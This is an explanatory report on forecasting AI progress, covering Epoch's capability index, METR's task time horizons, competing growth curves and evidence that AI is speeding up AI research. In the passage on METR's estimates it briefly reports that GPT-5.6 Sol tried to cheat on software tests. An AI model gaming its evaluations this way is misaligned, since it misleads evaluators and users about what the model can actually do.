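The interval covers scatter around the line but not the forecaster's own choices. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the growth rate by almost a quarter, to 0.42 units a year (with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46), and lowers the projection for 2028 to about 3.8. The choice of benchmarks seems to have less effect. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. Developers may tune their models to the benchmarks on which they advertise results, so Ho and colleagues also compared those benchmarks with ones that developers ignore. Capabilities were 0.12 units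 higher on the advertised benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of growth, but the difference could easily be chance.

Ho and colleagues ran one back-test, fitting the line to data up to the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The projection was slightly too low, and lower still when the fit included data from before 2023. They had deliberately chosen the worst cutoff date, just before the first reasoning models appeared. Every model that later raised the frontier in their data was a reasoning model.

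The same study roughly estimates how much of the trend comes from compute. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). If training compute grows fivefold a year, this contributes 0.27 units a year. After allowing for compute, frontier models improved by another 0.30 units a year, which Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods. Together these make 0.57 units a year, close to the observed 0.55.

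By these figures, the release date is a proxy for growth in compute and better methods in about equal parts. If compute only doubled each year while methods improved as before, growth would fall by more than a quarter, to about 0.41 units a year. A date curve fitted to past models would not show this slowdown. The split is uncertain because the three families gave quite different results, and better methods could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

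### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it introduced in October 2025. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. The index rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI now estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

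Epoch's table of scores allows a simple back-test. Six models raised the frontier between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line fitted to those six rises by 14.1 points a year and predicts 162.1 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. The line was off by 0.4 points after ten months, which is less than two weeks of growth.

That is a very small error, but the test is easier than a real forecast. Epoch has re-estimated the older scores using later data, and starting the line at the first reasoning model takes some hindsight. A forecaster who started it at GPT-4, in March 2023, would have estimated growth of 12.4 points a year, 12% lower than with the later start, and predicted a score of 158.5. That is four points too low, or more than three months of growth. Nearly half of the error was already there when GPT-5 was released,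 because the longer line was below GPT-5's score that day.

The frontier now appears to be ahead of the trend. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, puts it at 174, a score the line from the six models would not reach until spring 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Even if the record was set that recently, the frontier would be almost six points above the line, or about five months early.

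Part of that five-month lead may come from the measurement. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of growth. Globaia also lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's table lists the March 2023 version at 126, so the two may be using different editions of the index or different versions of the model. Given this uncertainty, the lead is too small to show that the growth rate has changed.

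## How is the length of tasks AI can complete projected?

Points on a capability index are hard to picture, so readers can't tell from a forecast in points what next year's models will be able to do. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain why they wanted an alternative to benchmark scores. Individual benchmarks were saturating ever faster, so no single one could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. Many also used artificial tasks, or tasks their designers had picked because current models failed them. The time horizon has no upper limit, so a model can progress from one-hour tasks to tasks of a day or a month. However, none of METR's own tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

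### The tasks and the human times

METR began with 170 tasks and moved to a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The new suite has 66 single-step tasks that take a person a few seconds, five of the research problems in RE-Bench, and 157 tasks from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A computer can mark every task. In one of the shortest, the model picks which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

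METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a note on the method's limitations, METR estimates that ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer, so this choice matters more than a 10% error in the horizon.

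When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person. Most long tasks are estimated this way. METR (2026) had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more.

### The success curve for one model

Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

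p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as logit(p) = β(ln h − ln t). This form closely resembles the formula behind the capability index, except that a task's difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the models' scores.

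METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups tasks that are variations on one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families. It then divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

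horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and therefore

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 on the original suite as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.815. With h, the 50% horizon, at 137 minutes, the 80% horizon is 137 × (1/4)^(1/0.815), or 25 minutes. The same curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour task.

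A 10% error in the 50% horizon makes little difference to these predictions. If GPT-5's true 50% horizon were 10% shorter, its chance of completing a task of 2 hours 17 minutes would be 48% instead of 50%. A 10% error in the slope, β, matters more for the 80% horizon. If β were 10% lower, the 50% horizon would stay the same but the 80% horizon would fall by 17%, to 21 minutes.

The curve describes a model's average chance of success on tasks of a given length, but that chance varies from task to task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

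METR also warns that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement, because two numbers determine the whole fitted curve. If a model starts to solve long tasks that it used to fail, the curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at short tasks. The method can't measure horizons at very high success rates. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, but METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length, which is more than the whole suite contains.

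### The series of horizons

METR plots the 50% horizons of leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The line corresponds to exponential growth:

h(T) = h₀ × 2^((T − T₀)/D)

h₀ is the horizon at a starting date T₀, and D is the doubling time. These are some of the results on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
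|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 h | – |

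The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The estimate for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Without enough failures on long tasks, METR can't put a firm upper limit on the horizon. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

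The choice of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon by much more than 10%. When METR measured the same models on a new suite of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes.

### The rival doubling times

The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. People now quote doubling times as short as 89 days, mainly because they fit the trend line to a different period. The table shows METR's January 2026 estimates, with 95% intervals where METR gives them, and the yearly growth each implies.

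| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. When it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models, the doubling time for the whole period was again 196 days.

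A line that starts in 2024 shows faster growth than one that starts in 2023, partly because it leaves out eight months with almost no progress. On the new suite, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The later start also leaves fewer models to fit, so the 89-day figure depends more on each of them.

For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, raising the growth rate by 26%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans seems to affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons changed much more.

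Many accounts from 2026 give a doubling time of about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes this figure to METR's original chart, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. The closest figure in the table is 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023 on the new suite. METR's note on limitations, written nine months after the paper, mentions roughly sixfold growth over those nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling time of about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in METR's release.

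Kwa and colleagues defined a month of work as 167 hours and projected that models would reach this horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is about five doublings short of that. If each doubling takes 196 days, models would reach a month in July 2028. At 131 days they would reach it in September 2027, and at 89 days in February 2027. The choice of period and suite therefore moves the date by almost a year and a half, compared with about two years for a tenfold error in the horizons if they double every seven months.

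Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, does little to show which rate is right. The three rates predict horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for it. METR's estimate of 12 hours is above all three, but its interval, from 5 to 66 hours, includes all three.

METR needed longer tasks to extend this work, and it announced a larger update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models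 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because many people could share the work. In its long tasks, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, the steps depend on one another.

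The horizon is also based on how long tasks take someone new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

METR's note stresses how imprecise the horizon estimates are. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, on the original suite, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who had helped lead the original study, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, the author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

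Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Growth was similarly exponential in other domains, so a forecaster who applies the software trend to them may estimate the growth rate roughly correctly but badly misjudge how long a task AI can complete. Within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, but improved on them at a similar pace.

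Even METR's software tasks may overstate what models can do at work, because developers can train models on any task that a computer can mark, and so the tests resemble that training more than most office work does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 to 27 times as long. Part of this gap may arise because specialists work faster than METR's contractors, but to explain all of it they would have to be 15 to 27 times faster, which is near or beyond the top of the 5-to-18-fold range.

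A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a company can automate. The model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

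It also isn't clear what a horizon of months or years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or it might need no feedback at all. METR has no tasks in which the model repeatedly consults a person, so its measurements can't show which is true.

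## Can the data show whether the trend will continue?

METR's trend line assumes that the time horizon grows exponentially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the same results, tries four curves in place of that line. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The reanalysis uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Like the capability index, it gives each AI model a single ability, but it gives every task its own difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random amount for each task, because two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The reanalysis tries four curves for ability over time. With a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and with a quadratic curve,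 the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. The table shows the average predicted date for each of two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
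| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give forecast dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals because the reanalysis treats the times humans take to complete the tasks as exact.

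The author compared the fits by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the others, which tests how well a curve fills gaps in the past, not how well it predicts later models. Still, the fitted power law bent upwards, so the data did not support slower-than-exponential growth within that family of curves. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the starting assumption about that date.

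A METR staff member replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected only the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law to fit the whole period. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data, and they again fit almost equally well. None matched the change of pace around Claude 3.5 Sonnet well.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

According to the reanalysis, METR also overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. An 80% horizon of one hour can mean that a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it solves 80% of all one-hour tasks. If a model's chances on an easy, a typical and a hard one-hour task are 98%, 80% and 20%, its average is only 66%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks but 0.8 minutes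 on all tasks, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

METR's staff agreed that the average over all tasks is the right quantity, but said their method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. METR's 80% horizon for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, between the reanalysis's 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for all tasks. The author conceded that METR doesn't measure typical tasks, but doubted that it measures the average either.

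A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about *twice* METR's for recent leading models. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken poor time estimates for differences in difficulty. One person recalled that only 60% of these time estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful, but the 80% horizon is clearly much less certain than the 50% horizon.

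This is a level error. The author thought it would move dates by no more than about a year, which is roughly right for the quadratic curve. But with the straight line, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. That is nearly five doublings at the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months.

### A curve that should already have levelled off

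Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put its inflection point, where growth in hours is fastest, at 6 June 2025. METR had placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues presented the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, which they didn't claim to have disproved.

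We can test the curve by estimating its ceiling, which is twice its height at the inflection in June. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite, which Ge and colleagues used. Their curve passes close to the measured horizons, so its height in June was probably no more than that, which would make its ceiling at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon above that ceiling, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. It came out the same month as the last of the 15 models in the fit but isn't one of them. This result alone proves little, because its 95% interval started below two hours.

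METR's later results come from a new suite, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about seven hours. METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the interval extends down to five, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. These results are imprecise, but together they make a seven-hour ceiling very unlikely.

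Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, which helps explain the early inflection. METR minimises the squared error in the horizon's logarithm, so an estimate that is double the measured horizon counts the same for every model. On the original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 8.5 minutes, so an estimate of double that is off by 8.5 minutes, or 72 when squared. A 10% error in GPT-5's horizon is 13.7 minutes, or 188 when squared. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore depends mostly on the newest few models, and the earlier years of steady doubling have little effect on it.

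The same choice affects the comparison of fits. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but METR didn't choose its curve to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two sources of progress:

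horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning at length before it answers, and "reasoning" is the ability added by training it to do so. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, with scales set by the constants γ₁ and γ₂. When base ability levels off, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the product of the two rising, so the product may look exponential although neither curve is. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

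Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and flattens after the last inflection. In the simplified version they analyse, all the components grow at the same rate, so growth slows from the first inflection onwards. METR's measured trend sped up during 2024, which the fitted model can accommodate because it gives reasoning its own, steeper curve.

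The fitted model also implies a limit on the horizon that Ge and colleagues don't state. In the model, reasoning is at half its ceiling in June 2026, so further gains in reasoning can at most double the horizon. Base ability is past half of its ceiling, so further gains there would multiply the horizon by less than two. Together, these limits keep it below four times its June 2026 level. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, it would reach four times that level in late February 2027.

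Nobody has yet been able to test this. The model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, and by then METR could no longer measure leading models reliably with its suite. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol span a 24-fold range, which is too wide to establish a starting level for measuring a fourfold rise.

The assumptions that the two abilities multiply and that two are enough are also untested. Data quality and model design could each have its own curve. Ge and colleagues say that growth will continue if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, but they leave open whether to expect one. A supporter of the general idea could add another curve after each breakthrough, so only the forecast from the fitted version, with its two dated inflections, can turn out to be wrong.

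### Has progress already sped up?

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, and METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same break in the index's original units, with growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence can then confirm.

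Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a better test. It fits eight curves to early data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checks how well each predicts later models' results. It then adds one more result to the early data and repeats the test. The main comparison uses predictions for the following six months. Three of the four measures accelerated: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For these three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, generally gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

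Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A one-time switch to a steeper straight line looks much like continuous acceleration over two years of data, but the two diverge when extended.

The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The index also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they don't show whether progress has also sped up on work that is harder to check.

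The cause of the change in 2024 is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of METR's faster trend to February or March 2024, several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. Several models that don't reason at length are on the faster trend as well. Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things around the same time, including how much computing power models use when answering and how much developers train them by trial and error. A forecaster who extends the faster trend assumes that its causes will last, without knowing which mattered most.

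### AI's contribution to AI research

Progress could accelerate again if AI systems help to build their successors, because each better system would speed up the research that leads to the next. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of whether this is already happening at Anthropic, after 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. Its main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since.

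METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own. In informal polls, staff thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

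Progress can accelerate at one company without accelerating across the whole frontier. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic was partly catching up or because other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

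Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

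The same measurements fit two accounts of what will happen next. According to Globaia, writers at Scheme pointed out that the speed-up could be a one-time jump or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If the loop is real, one forecasting model gives four to five years' worth. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the gain from Mythos could be temporary, because Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute for that model and later models could return to a slower pace. The post also notes that its rough estimate of the compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, matches the longer industry trend, so it isn't clear that the amount was unusual.

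### When each doubling takes 10% less time

Forecasters have to assign a probability to continued acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025 and considered three cases: each doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less or 10% more. Lifland gave these cases probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, in that order, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows how many months each case takes.

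| Number of doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Constant | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 18 | 22.5 | 27 |
| 10 | 29 | 45 | 72 |
| 20 | 40 | 90 | 258 |

The versions differ by less than a month after two doublings and by three and a half years after ten. In the accelerating version, infinitely many doublings take a total of 45 months (4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1), so the horizon would become infinite in December 2028.

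A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no upper limit to its horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that people find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, because the skills needed for long projects carry over. They add that this may not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

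AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast with one that puts full automation of coding three to five years later. The model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, or later still if doublings become harder. With one set of choices for the other parameters, plain exponential growth gives a date of 2035. There is very little evidence about the right value for this factor, because it mostly concerns horizons far longer than anyone has measured.

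The AI Futures team has since broadened its evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the model based on METR's coding horizons the original version, and says better modelling and evidence have made the team somewhat more confident. METR's Anthropic study still surprised them. Globaia reports that in August even the most bullish of the forecasters had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance.

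### What could slow progress down

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever. Three more years at that rate would require 125 times as much compute per training run, and developers would have to find the chips, electricity and money. Ho and colleagues say their straight line could fail if compute growth slows. They estimate that compute accounts for about half of the growth in capability. A slowdown could also reduce the other half, which comes from better methods, because researchers need compute to test them.

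Revenue has so far grown quickly enough to sustain the trend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. The combined growth rate would stop rising, and might fall, if Anthropic's growth slowed. Power stations and data centres also take years to build, so companies have to order them long before they know whether the revenue will arrive.

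The cost of running models could limit the trend even if training continues to scale. Part of the recent gain comes from letting models use more computing power for each task, and a developer can't increase that indefinitely without making the model more expensive than a person. In early 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that models still cost much less than people, about a thirtieth as much on the median task and perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much on average. If longer tasks need disproportionately more computing power, a model could reach a longer horizon on METR's chart but cost more than most customers would pay.

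However, the cost of a given ability has fallen quickly. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from past prices that a system matching people in speed and cost would become 30 times faster and cheaper in about seven months, with an 80% interval of one month to four years. A high running cost may therefore delay the use of a new ability more than its development.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against an imminent plateau, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information and said it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

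Progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Curves fitted to past scores don't reflect such a decision, and Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow development.

### Which curves remain possible

The data make some trend shapes very unlikely. Kwa and colleagues found that adding the same number of hours each year fits METR's results much worse than exponential growth does. A plateau at about seven hours doesn't fit the later measurements. A single constant rate since 2023 fits three of Epoch AI's four measures poorly; the exception is WeirdML.

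The time horizon could keep growing exponentially at the recent pace, grow faster, or plateau at a higher level. A plateau is hard to rule out because a logistic curve drops below the matching exponential only gradually. Its percentage shortfall equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling is 120 hours, a 12-hour horizon is only 10% below the exponential. If the ceiling is 24 hours, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to detect either shortfall.

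## How far does a 10% error move the predicted date?

A 10% error can move a predicted date by two weeks or by more than a year, depending on what the 10% refers to and how far away the target is. For benchmark scores, it also depends on how close the forecast score is to the benchmark's ceiling.

### Ten points on a logistic curve

On a logistic curve, the best score reaches p at the date

t = t₀ + ln(p/(1 − p)) / k

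where t₀ is the date at which the score is 50% and k is the monthly rise in the logit. Take an invented benchmark on which the best score rises from 10% to 90% in 24 months. The logit goes from −2.20 to 2.20, a rise of 4.39, so k is 4.39/24, or 0.183 a month.

Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50% on a given date and the actual score is 40%. The logit of 40% is −0.41, so the trend needs another 0.41/0.183 = 2.2 months to reach 50%. If the forecast is 90% and the actual score is 80%, the logits are 2.20 and 1.39, and the gap of 0.81 takes 4.4 months to close. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a benchmark that goes from 10% to 90% in half the time.

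| Forecast score | Actual score | Gap in logits | Delay, 24-month benchmark | Delay, 12-month benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.41 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 80% | 70% | 0.54 | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 90% | 80% | 0.81 | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 95% | 85% | 1.21 | 6.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 89% | 2.50 | 13.7 months | 6.8 months |

Ten points take longer to gain near the ceiling because the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each month, here 1.2. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 85% to 95% multiplies them by 3.4, since failures have to fall from 15 in a hundred to 5. The invented benchmark gains 4.6 points a month when the score is 50%, 1.6 at 90% and 0.9 at 95%. A small error in points on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore mean an error of months in the predicted date.

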